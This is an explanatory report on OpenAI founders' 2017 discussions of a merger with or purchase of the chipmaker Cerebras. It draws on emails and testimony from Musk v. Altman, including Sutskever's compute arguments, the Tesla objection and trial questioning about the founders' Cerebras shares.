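# OpenAI's 2017 plan to buy or merge with the chipmaker Cerebras

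## OpenAI, Cerebras and the lawsuit that made the talks public

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Cerebras Systems, a California company founded in 2016, builds unusually large processors for AI. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed combining the two. They considered a merger, and also a purchase of Cerebras by Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, one of the founders. No deal followed, and the idea stayed private until Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the two sides began to publish their old correspondence.

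### OpenAI in mid-2017

Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, were its co-chairs, but Musk also ran Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Two other founders, chief technology officer Greg Brockman and research director Ilya Sutskever, managed the laboratory day to day. The four wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very broad range of tasks, and they worried that Google would get there first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence, opens with a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI, it had better be someone other than Google.

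The money came largely from Musk. In a November 2015 email in the same compilation, sent before the launch, he urged the others to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He gave far less, $38 million in the laboratory's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees and 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips, mostly from Nvidia, on which it trained its models. Both numbers come from an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 July and that OpenAI (2024) later published. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost no more than $12 million and that running it over the following year would cost another $5–6 million. The total was nearly half of everything Musk gave OpenAI. Even with 5,000 GPUs,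 OpenAI would have been far behind. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. These were guesses, though Sutskever had worked at Google and was better placed than most to make them. Google had also designed its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

Sutskever had explained to Musk in an update a month earlier why so much computing power had recently become necessary. In the past, a big cluster let researchers run many experiments side by side but did not speed up any single one, so a university group could keep pace with Google. Newer methods let hundreds of GPUs work together on one experiment, which could then be about 100 times larger than one run on a single machine in similar time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100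 times. OpenAI was already running into this limit in its work on a program that played the video game Dota 2.

Until then OpenAI had looked for compute at a discount. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth for $10 million. By mid-2017 Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost something under $10 billion, which was too much for any discount to cover. Owning a chipmaker also fit poorly with OpenAI's nonprofit status from the start, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors to raise that kind of sum, or to use as payment for another company.

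### Cerebras and its chip

Cerebras had five founders: Andrew Feldman, who became chief executive, Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, all five came from SeaMicro, a maker of energy-efficient servers. Feldman and Lauterbach had started SeaMicro, and the chipmaker AMD bought it for $334 million in 2012.

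Contrary Research puts Cerebras's first funding round, in late 2016, at over $25 million. Data Phoenix gives $27 million and names the venture capital firm Benchmark as the lead investor. The evidence for the next two rounds is thinner. StartupIntros, a startup database, lists $25 million in January 2017 and $65 million in June 2017, and dates both to the first of the month, which looks like rounding. If those figures are right, Cerebras had raised well over $100 million by the time OpenAI's founders were discussing it, around three times what Musk gave OpenAI. More than half of Cerebras's money would have arrived only weeks before, leaving the company little reason to sell cheaply.

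Cerebras did not yet have a product in 2017. It revealed its first chip in 2019, so a prospective buyer had to judge the design and the people behind it.

Cerebras's design was a wafer-scale chip. Manufacturers normally print hundreds of chips, such as GPUs, on a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as a single processor about the size of a dinner plate. Its first chip covered roughly 46,000 square millimetres and held 1.2 trillion transistors, while the largest GPU at the time covered 815 square millimetres and held 21.1 billion.

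Making a chip from an uncut wafer keeps memory close to the processing cores. A neural network is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training means multiplying by those weights and adjusting them repeatedly. A GPU multiplies quickly but has little memory on the chip, so the weights have to move in from separate memory chips and out again. If the network is too big for one GPU, engineers split it across many, and data also has to move between them. According to Contrary Research, communication between chips is more than 100 times slower than communication within one, and the processing cores sit idle while they wait. An uncut wafer has room for memory beside the cores and for tens of thousands of wires between them, so much less data has to leave the chip. Sutskever had described a similar problem to Musk in June. OpenAI wanted to run one big experiment fast, and with GPUs that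 meant connecting hundreds of separate chips.

Every wafer has some defects. Manufacturers of ordinary chips discard the pieces that contain them and sell the rest, but Cerebras makes only one chip per wafer. Suppose that half of all 815-square-millimetre chips come out perfect and that defects fall at random. The first Cerebras chip had about 56 times that area, so its chance of coming out perfect would be one half multiplied by itself 56 times, or about one in 70 million billion. A wafer-scale chip therefore has to work despite its defects. Trilogy Systems never solved this problem, though it had raised over $200 million in the 1980s to build a chip 2.5 inches on a side, at a time when manufacturers could reliably manage a quarter of an inch. Cerebras's founders sought out Trilogy veterans, as well as people in the military and intelligence world who had worked on large chips and who told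 them that a much bigger one was impossible. The founders added spare cores and routed the wiring around bad spots, as makers of memory chips already did.

Power and cooling are harder too, because so much silicon in one place draws a lot of current and gives off a lot of heat. Cerebras eventually built its own enclosure, with backup power supplies and a closed loop of cooling water, and it sells complete computers instead of chips. A buyer in 2017 would have been paying for that engineering as well as the chip.

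Cerebras eventually succeeded. By February 2026 investors valued it at $23 billion, and a few weeks earlier it had reportedly agreed to supply OpenAI with more than $10 billion of hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras raises $1B more for its wafer-size AI chip* (2026). These figures give people on both sides a reason to remember the 2017 talks in a flattering light, though they don't show what Cerebras looked like at the time.

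### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. Local News Matters reported that he dropped that case, filed a larger one in federal court on 5 August 2024 and later added Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main investor, as a defendant. The federal case, formally Musk v. Altman, is also known informally as Musk v. OpenAI.

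Musk's original complaint included antitrust, securities and racketeering claims, but the main claims were narrower by the time of the trial. Musk argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached it with Microsoft's help by turning the laboratory into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted them to give up $134 billion, Local News Matters reported. The defendants denied everything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, they replied that Musk was suing to help xAI, had waited too long, and had done the same things he was now complaining about. The last argument made 2017 relevant, because Musk's complaint looked weaker if he had wanted to turn OpenAI into a company that year. OpenAI published messages about Cerebras while making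 that argument.

In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial, Law360 reported. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They rejected his claim against Microsoft on the same ground, SFist (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "substantial" evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

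The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates: 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two are exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal suit. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates, and the jury agreed. It therefore never had to decide who had promised what in 2017 or why the Cerebras deal fell through.

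Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". The verdict did not cover his antitrust claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) described a possible second phase of the trial to deal with them. In July, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider them. A ruling on these claims would be unlikely to cover the 2017 talks.

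### How the documents came out

OpenAI published a first batch of old emails in March 2024, days after the state suit. A larger set came out with Musk's federal court filing of November 2024. OpenAI responded on 13 December 2024 with a long post that includes three 2017 messages that name Cerebras: Sutskever's email of 12 July; a 13 July text exchange between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI; and a 20 September email from Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman. The litigation also made parts of Brockman's personal journal public in early 2026. The trial followed in April and May, with three weeks of testimony and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), hundreds of pieces of evidence.

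Both sides chose which emails to make public, and they chose ones that supported their case. Musk's lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI's founders had promised him a charity. OpenAI titled its December post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* and arranged the messages under headings that supported that claim. The emails are real, but one that helped neither side had little chance of being picked. The witnesses testified under oath and could be cross-examined, but they were describing events nearly nine years old, with a great deal of money at stake.

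The redactions matter more for Cerebras than for most of the story because several are in passages about hardware. In the 12 July email, OpenAI blacked out the name of a man who said he could build a competing chip, along with several lines at the end. A long passage is also missing from a 21 July email in which Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a business that did both AI research and hardware. A plan that Brockman sent to Musk in January 2018 has the name of his proposed custom AI computer removed, so it is unclear whether the computer was Cerebras's.

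Some of the discussion did not take place in writing. Sutskever wanted to explain his idea for securing Cerebras's chips on a call. In December 2018, long after the talks had ended, Altman offered to update Musk on OpenAI's thinking about hardware but said he would rather not put it in an email. A gap in the correspondence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was happening.

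## What the 2017 emails and messages say

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, that such ideas came from top people, and that huge computer clusters mattered less. By the summer of 2017 he had largely changed his mind and put hardware first. He explained why in two emails, on 12 June and 12 July, which OpenAI later published.

### The case for hardware

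In June Sutskever estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and said that running many at once helped much less. His example was the program that played Dota 2. Each experiment on the version with one player per side already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and he expected the full game, with five per side, to need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should work out "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

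A month later Sutskever made the argument more general. AI breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took between 7 and 10 days to train. He attributed this to human psychology. When an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of the details and struggle to improve on it, and when it takes less time, they train a bigger model. If nobody will wait much more than 10 days, the largest useful experiment is the largest one a laboratory's computers can finish in that time, so hardware limits what its researchers can discover. Sutskever compared this to physics, where a particle accelerator that is too small will not reveal how the universe works, however clever the physicists are. He conceded that several key ideas were still missing, but he thought researchers with enough hardware would find them.

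By his numbers, Google Brain had an estimated 100,000 GPUs, about 167 times OpenAI's 600. If each laboratory could put all its GPUs to work on a single experiment, OpenAI would have needed about four and a half years to repeat what Google Brain could do in 10 days. With 5,000 GPUs, it would still have needed 200 days. OpenAI could not afford to match Google Brain. Sutskever's upper limit of $12 million for about 4,400 extra GPUs works out at roughly $2,700 each. At that price, catching up would have cost around $270 million, or seven times everything Musk gave OpenAI, and running that many GPUs would have cost at least another $100 million a year.

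These ratios exaggerate Google's lead, because nobody in 2017 could make 100,000 GPUs work on one experiment. Sutskever's best example was from Facebook, which had trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, and that required specially configured connections between them. OpenAI already had more than twice that many GPUs. Most of Google's were presumably running separate experiments in parallel, which Sutskever thought much less useful. The 10-day rule was also flexible, and laboratories have since trained their largest models for months. The limit on how many GPUs could work together strengthens the case for a new chip, because if only a few hundred processors can be combined, it is better to have faster ones than more of them.

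Sutskever also expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, as companies built chips designed to do many calculations at once. In that case, a new chip in 2019 would be 100 times as fast as a GPU from 2017, and 1,000 of them would match Google Brain's entire stock. OpenAI could catch up without spending what Google had spent. But if the new chip were on general sale, Google could buy many more of them, so OpenAI would get ahead only if it had a chip that Google couldn't buy.

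Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed four things: the best results in the field every year, 5,000 GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He saw two possible sources of that advantage. One was a four-chip card that a man whose name OpenAI redacted said he could build in two years. Sutskever considered the card equivalent to a "TPU 3.0" and thought that enough of them would put OpenAI almost level with Google. The other was Cerebras, whose design he rated far higher. He wrote that, "if they're real", exclusive access "would put us far ahead of the competition".

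The condition matters because Cerebras had no product to test. Sutskever was also optimistic about what engineers could do and how soon. In the same email he promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them) by the end of August. Researchers were still working on that problem years later. He predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and it wasn't. But he also wrote on 20 July that the Dota program was on track to beat every human player within a month, and it beat the best one-against-one players on 11 August. His enthusiasm for Cerebras shows that he took the design seriously, but it is weak evidence that the chip would have arrived on time.

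### From a "structural idea" to merger terms

OpenAI couldn't have afforded exclusive access to the chips as a customer, because it would have had to compensate Cerebras for giving up all its other customers. Combining the two organisations would have avoided this problem, which is probably why Sutskever described his plan for getting the chips as a "structural idea". He wanted to explain it on a call after "more due diligence" on the company, and the word "more" suggests that the checks had already started. His comparison with Google's chip also suggests this, since he must have learned about Cerebras's design somehow, and the company didn't show its chip in public until two years later. Most likely, OpenAI and Cerebras were already talking by 12 July.

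Musk had heard about the idea by the evening of 13 July, when Zilis texted Brockman to ask how a meeting with Musk had gone. Brockman replied "Went well!" and summarized the topics. On GPUs, Musk had told them to do what they needed to do. On Cerebras, Brockman wrote that "we talked about the reverse merger idea a bit". He didn't explain the phrase, so Zilis had probably heard it before. He didn't say what Musk thought of the idea.

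The conversation then moved on, "independent of cerebras", to OpenAI's legal structure. Musk thought that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In its 2024 summary of this exchange, OpenAI wrote that "we proposed an idea to merge with a hardware startup" and then quoted the remarks about structure, leaving out the words "independent of cerebras". Brockman had treated the merger and the legal structure as separate questions that came up in the same meeting, but the summary makes the merger look like the reason for reconsidering the nonprofit. Musk was also still seeking donations, and Brockman ended his message by reporting that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask someone for one.

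A week later, on 20 July, Sutskever ended his regular update to Musk and Brockman with three tasks for the weeks ahead: designing the for-profit company, negotiating "merger terms" with Cerebras, and doing some further due diligence on Cerebras.

This is the most businesslike mention of Cerebras in the correspondence from that summer. OpenAI did not include it in the December 2024 post, but it appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By then the founders' interest had gone beyond the chip itself, and they meant to discuss terms. However, the mention is only a list of plans at the end of an update that was mostly about robot hands and video games, and it does not establish whether negotiations ever began. Altman was not a named recipient of this email or the one of 12 July, though he may well have heard about the idea from the others.

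On 21 July Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and suggested it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit that did AI research until the end of 2017, become an "AI research + hardware for-profit" in 2018, and later become a government project, at an unknown date. Musk answered that he had a "tentative game plan" of his own and wanted to talk at the weekend.

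Brockman didn't name Cerebras in the part of this email that OpenAI left visible. But he wrote it a day after the list, and it is hard to see how else OpenAI could have become a hardware company in five months. Its staff were mostly software people. When Zilis spoke to Brockman and Sutskever in late August, they were confident they could build up the software side but not the hardware side, and they hoped Musk would put some of his time into it. The man with the four-chip card was another possibility, but his card was two years away.

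Cerebras does not appear in Zilis's notes from that conversation, which she sent to Musk on 28 August. She listed seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever were still trying to settle about the new company, including who would control it, how to divide the shares and how much money to raise. They wanted to raise much more than $100 million because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much, and Zilis suggested an initial $200 million to $1 billion. A merger with Cerebras would have affected both how the shares were divided and how much money was needed. Either Brockman and Sutskever had put the idea aside until the new company existed, or they no longer expected it to happen soon.

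### What a reverse merger could have meant

A reverse merger is usually a way for a private company to get onto the stock market. It merges into a listed company, often one with little business of its own, and the private company's owners end up in charge of the combined firm. Cerebras was not listed, so Brockman can't have meant exactly that. Nobody defined the term in the messages, so what follows is inference.

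The word "reverse" makes the most sense if the plan was for OpenAI to merge into Cerebras. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer survives and absorbs the other company. OpenAI wanted Cerebras, but Cerebras had the more useful legal form because it was already a business, with shares it could give to researchers and sell to investors. OpenAI's people could have moved into Cerebras and taken over its leadership, and OpenAI would have become a for-profit company and acquired a chip in one step.

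The deal would also have been legally awkward, because a charity can't give its assets to private shareholders. The nonprofit would have needed fair payment for its research and equipment, perhaps as shares in the combined company. Cerebras's investors would have had to give up a large part of their company to a laboratory that had no revenue and relied on donations.

Alternatively, the founders could have set up a new for-profit company and merged Cerebras into it, with Cerebras's shareholders exchanging their shares for shares in the new company. The nonprofit could have continued separately. Sutskever's list of 20 July fits this version better, since he put the design of the for-profit structure ahead of the merger terms. But this would have been a fairly ordinary merger, and it is not clear why anyone would call it a reverse merger. The idea may also have changed during the week between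 the two messages. Neither version would have required much cash, because the founders would have paid mostly in shares, which must have appealed to a laboratory struggling to afford 5,000 GPUs.

### The Cerebras and Tesla passage

Tesla first comes up in connection with Cerebras in a long email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September, on behalf of himself and Brockman. By then the founders were close to an agreement on the new company, and most of the email is about Sutskever and Brockman's fear that Musk would have too much control over it. Cerebras comes up later, in the part addressed to Musk, as one of "a few smaller concerns".

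Sutskever wrote "In the event we decide to buy Cerebras", so as far as he knew, nobody had made a decision yet. He predicted that the purchase would go through Tesla ("my strong sense is that it'll be done through Tesla"), and asked why they should do it that way if they could also do it from within OpenAI. He pointed out that Tesla has a duty to maximise its shareholders' return, which was not aligned with OpenAI's mission, so the result might not be the best one for OpenAI.

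Sutskever objected to Tesla buying Cerebras and preferred that OpenAI buy it. His "strong sense" also suggests that he was working from hints, since he would not have needed to guess if the four of them had agreed on a Tesla purchase. He raised the point with Musk, who ran Tesla, so he probably thought Musk favoured the idea. However, neither OpenAI's post nor the compilation includes a 2017 message in which Musk proposes it.

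What Sutskever had written in July helps explain the objection. He had wanted Cerebras because OpenAI would have the chips and its competitors would not. If Tesla had owned the company, Tesla would have decided who got the chips, and its directors could have put cars first or sold chips to Google if that paid better. Sutskever didn't state this reasoning explicitly, or address the obvious reply that a for-profit OpenAI would have had shareholders too. But five days earlier, Musk had arranged for the new company to be registered as a public benefit corporation, whose directors are supposed to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That gave OpenAI's mission some legal standing that it would not have had at Tesla.

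In July, Sutskever and Brockman had written about a merger, and now Sutskever wrote about buying Cerebras. He may have been using the words loosely. But a purchase through Tesla would have been a different kind of deal, because Tesla was a large listed company that could pay in cash or its own shares. OpenAI would not have needed a new legal form or its own investors.

Some press coverage missed these distinctions. DatacenterDynamics reported that the emails revealed a "plan" for OpenAI to partner with Tesla on the deal. It quoted Sutskever's sentence about Tesla but left out the next one, in which he asked why they should do it that way. Capacity Media's *OpenAI, Tesla mulled buying Cerebras* had a heading about a joint Tesla and OpenAI proposal, although its text correctly said that Sutskever wanted OpenAI to be the buyer. The correspondence contains no joint proposal, only a merger idea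 from OpenAI's side in July and an objection in September to a purchase by Tesla that may never have gone beyond conversation.

In his emails from the summer of 2017, Sutskever worried about how many GPUs OpenAI could afford and how many Google had. He wanted Cerebras because he thought its design was much better. A headline on the Tom's Hardware forum, *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017*, attributes the plan to a predicted shortage of Nvidia chips, but Sutskever did not give that reason in the emails.

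### What is missing

OpenAI's earlier negotiations with Microsoft make a useful comparison, because the same compilation includes the draft terms from September 2016. The terms run to several pages and cover the price, the three-year length of the deal, the location of the computers, the guaranteed level of service and which company's lawyers would write the contract. Altman, Musk and Musk's aide Sam Teller then argued over them by email, and within five days Microsoft had dropped the parts that Musk disliked.

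Leaving aside an email from Brockman that emerged at trial, the published correspondence from 2017 contains no price or term sheet for a Cerebras deal and no valuation of either side. It includes no message from anyone identified as working at Cerebras, so it doesn't show whether the company wanted a merger or had even received an offer. It also doesn't include the results of the due diligence, so Sutskever's question of whether the chips were real remains unanswered.

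The emails and messages don't record a decision about Cerebras. Musk replied to the email of 20 September within nine minutes, breaking off the talks about the new company, and didn't mention Cerebras or Tesla. Two days later, Zilis sent him a summary of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's positions. It covered the nonprofit structure, the damage to trust among the founders and the prospects for raising donations, but not Cerebras.

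## What the participants said later

The published emails include nothing from Cerebras's side. In May 2026, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, confirmed to TechCrunch that the acquisition talks had taken place as the emails describe. OpenAI's founders had therefore gone beyond internal planning and talked to the company. Feldman's confirmation doesn't include a price or say who would have owned the combined business. He was not under oath, and the emails had been public for well over a year. The story that OpenAI wanted Cerebras before Cerebras had a product was also useful publicity in the month the chipmaker went public, though OpenAI could easily have denied the story if it were invented.

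Musk's side called Brockman as a witness at the trial on 4 May, and he disclosed that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). His testimony is good evidence even nine years later, because share ownership leaves records that would have made a false answer risky, and the admission helped his opponent. The published 2017 messages that name Cerebras contain no mention of any of the founders having money in it.

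Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Zilis testified too. Sutskever could have explained what the due diligence found, and Musk could have said whether he wanted Tesla to be the buyer. Any answers they gave on these points got little attention because the press was mostly interested in other things. Reports on Sutskever's testimony focused on whether Altman could be trusted. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) described messages suggesting that Zilis had kept Musk informed about OpenAI's decisions after he left its board. Cerebras came up in the attack on Altman, but as one of his investments.

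### The founders' shares

The trial revealed that Altman owned around 89,000 Cerebras shares and Brockman about 78,000, according to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving as Cerebras, Nvidia & Market Indexes Soar*. Cerebras went public on 14 May, the day the two sides made their closing arguments. At the offering price of $185, Altman's shares were worth $16.5 million and Brockman's $14.4 million. By the end of the day the price had reached $311, which made them worth about $27.6 million and $24 million. Each man held less than 0.03% of the company, which was then valued at $95 billion.

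What they paid is not public, but it was probably not much. Foundation Capital, one of Cerebras's first venture capital backers, invested $36.8 million in total, which Newcomer calculated had grown 129-fold by the end of the first day of trading. If Brockman and Altman paid the same average price per share as Foundation, Brockman's stake cost about $190,000 and Altman's about $215,000. They would have paid less if they bought at the very beginning and more if they bought later.

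The size of the first funding round also supports this. Benchmark and Foundation Capital each contributed $10 million and the venture firm Eclipse around $6.5 million, alongside individual investors. Data Phoenix put the whole round at $27 million, which leaves roughly half a million dollars for all the individuals combined. Altman and Brockman could have been among them, but Newcomer doesn't name the individuals, and the figures are too rounded to infer much more.

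The dates of the purchases are harder to establish. Cerebras lists both men as investors on its website, without saying when they invested. It describes Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman as a former chief technology officer of Stripe, the payments company he worked for before OpenAI. These job titles can't date the investments, because Altman didn't become chief executive until 2019 and his entry must have been written or updated after that. The testimony suggests that Brockman probably owned shares during at least part of the summer of 2017, since the only discussions about buying Cerebras in the published correspondence took place between July and September of that year. There is no comparable evidence for Altman, who might have invested before, during or after the talks.

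It matters a lot whether Brockman bought his shares before or after July. If he already owned them when the talks began, he had an innocent conflict of interest. He might have come across Cerebras as an investor and thought OpenAI could use its chip, which would also help explain how Sutskever knew about the design two years before the company showed it in public. If Brockman bought the shares once OpenAI was considering a deal, he was investing in a company he knew his employer might soon buy, which would be much harder to defend.

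### The argument about self-dealing

As an officer of OpenAI who also held shares in Cerebras, Brockman would have been on both sides of a merger. Cerebras's shareholders would have gained from a higher price, which OpenAI would have wanted to keep low. Paying in shares would not have removed this conflict, because the two sides would still have had to agree on how many shares in the combined company each Cerebras share was worth. A higher number would have benefited Brockman at the nonprofit's expense.

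Musk's lawyers made a broader case, in which Cerebras was one example among several. Steven Molo, who led the questioning, began with Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which Brockman agreed was worth almost $30 billion and had cost him nothing. To show that Brockman had wanted to get rich, Molo cited an August 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman confirmed that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, meaning he had to put its interests ahead of his own. Molo then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Local News Matters reported that Brockman struggled to answer before conceding that he hadn't.

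Molo next went through several deals between OpenAI and companies that Brockman partly owned, and accused him of a conflict of interest in each. Brockman had stakes in Cerebras and in Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman faced similar questions when he testified the following week. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, three companies in which Altman had a financial interest.

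The lawyers also argued that Brockman was not independent of Altman. In 2017 Altman had given him a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth. Musk learned of this from Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office and had heard it from Altman. Birchall warned Musk by email that Brockman might now have "greater allegiance to Sam", and Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know that he "would say it quite like that". Brockman would also have had an indirect interest in Altman's Cerebras shares if the family office owned them, but it isn't clear that it did.

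The overall argument is that two of OpenAI's leaders, one of them financially tied to the other, used a charity to make themselves rich and steered its business towards companies they owned. Brockman admitted the duty, the OpenAI stake and the Cerebras shares. To prove self-dealing, Musk's lawyers would also have needed to show that Brockman hid his interest from the people making the decision, and that he pushed for a deal he wouldn't otherwise have wanted or for worse terms than OpenAI could have got.

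This would have been difficult for the 2017 talks, because OpenAI never bought Cerebras, so it didn't overpay and Brockman didn't profit from a sale. His likely gain would also have been small. If he had paid about $190,000 for his shares and a buyer had offered double, he would have made $190,000. That was little compared with the $10 million from Altman, or with the 11% of the planned for-profit company that he and Sutskever each proposed to take. If that company had been worth $1 billion, his share would have been worth $110 million. He had a much stronger financial reason to want the for-profit company to succeed than to get a good price for Cerebras, although buying Cerebras might have helped with both.

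The messages from 2017 don't fit the accusation very well either. Sutskever gave technical reasons for wanting the chip, and in September, writing for himself and Brockman, he questioned whether Tesla should be the buyer. A Cerebras investor who mainly wanted to make money from the sale should have welcomed Tesla, which could have paid in cash or in shares that were easy to sell, while OpenAI was struggling to pay for GPUs. Musk would also have had a conflict of interest if Tesla had been the buyer, because he ran Tesla and co-chaired OpenAI, though the others at least knew about that conflict.

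It is less clear whether Musk knew about Brockman's shares. Brockman testified that he had not discussed his compensation with Musk directly, but that answer was about the family office. It suggests that the founders didn't always tell one another about their finances, though Brockman may still have told Musk about his Cerebras shares.

The accusation is more serious for OpenAI's later contract to buy computing power from Cerebras, because that deal went ahead and both men still owned shares. OpenAI agreed to spend billions of dollars and could eventually receive about 11% of Cerebras, according to Newcomer. A big order from a famous customer raises the value of a chip company and of its shareholders' stakes. Cerebras also lists Adam D'Angelo as an investor. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could not have influenced the 2017 talks, but he would not have been neutral about a later contract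 if he still held his shares.

### OpenAI's reply

Brockman said that OpenAI's mission had always come before money for him. He also pointed to the stake the nonprofit had gained in the for-profit company, worth as much as $200 billion, which in his view made the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in the world. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, dismissed the questioning as "a frustrated lawyer yelling at a witness". Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, asked people to imagine the president of St. Jude, the children's hospital, behaving as Brockman had.

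The nonprofit's wealth is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI abandoned its charity, but it doesn't address conflicts of interest. A charity can do very well while one of its officers profits improperly from a contract. To answer an accusation of that kind, OpenAI would have needed to show that Brockman and Altman had told the board about their Cerebras shares, that people with no stake in Cerebras had approved the deal, and that the terms were fair. For 2017, it could more simply have replied that there was no deal to approve. A careful organisation would still have wanted the shares disclosed before anyone discussed merger terms, because an officer with a conflict may shape the offer before the board votes.

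When his character was attacked in court, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo told the jury in his closing argument that five witnesses, including Sutskever and Musk, had said otherwise. Their opinions may bear on how far to believe Altman's uncorroborated statements, but they can't establish when he bought his shares or whether he told his colleagues. Outside the court, the House Oversight Committee had written to ask for more information about his conflicts of interest. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on any of this.

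### Brockman's journal

Brockman explained the journal entry by saying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The journal is better evidence of what he wanted in 2017 than his testimony is. He wrote it for himself, years before the lawsuit, and the entry dates from August, between Sutskever's plan to negotiate merger terms and the email about Tesla. In court he was a defendant with a fortune to protect, so he was unlikely to say that money came first. The journal isn't neutral either, because Musk's lawyers chose which entries to show the jury, and people don't act on everything they write in journals.

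The entry is about whether OpenAI should become a business, not about Cerebras, and at 2017 prices Brockman's Cerebras shares could not have brought him anywhere near a billion dollars. Musk's lawyers could use the entry to argue that Brockman wanted a for-profit OpenAI partly for the money, but it does little to support the idea that he wanted OpenAI to buy Cerebras because he owned some of it.

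## Why no deal followed

None of the 2017 documents that Musk and OpenAI have released contains a reason for dropping Cerebras. After September, the released correspondence doesn't mention the company until the following March. Four things could have stopped a deal: a quarrel over who would control OpenAI, a shortage of money, the disagreement about Tesla, and Cerebras's lack of a working chip. More than one may have mattered, but the record supports some better than others.

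### The quarrel over control

The new for-profit company would have owned the hardware, so the founders had to agree about the company before they could buy a chipmaker. On 28 August Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever could probably accept him having nearly full control at first if he gave OpenAI five to ten hours a week. In return they wanted an ironclad agreement to spread control after two or three years, so that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company. He soon resumed negotiating. A week later Zilis and Brockman were discussing his demand for 50% to 60% of the shares, which had sounded "fairly non-negotiable".

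Musk set out his terms for the board on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could have kept a newcomer out. Once Musk had filled his four seats, he could have stayed in control for as long as he liked. According to OpenAI, he also insisted on being chief executive.

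Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the proposed structure, but while considering their final commitment on 19 September, by their own account, they realised they had made a mistake. The next day they wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered "Discussions are over" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Within the hour he added that the earlier offer was no longer available. By 22 September, Altman told Zilis, almost everyone at OpenAI knew that there would be no for-profit. OpenAI had therefore lost the company that would have owned the hardware and the shares that could have paid for Cerebras.

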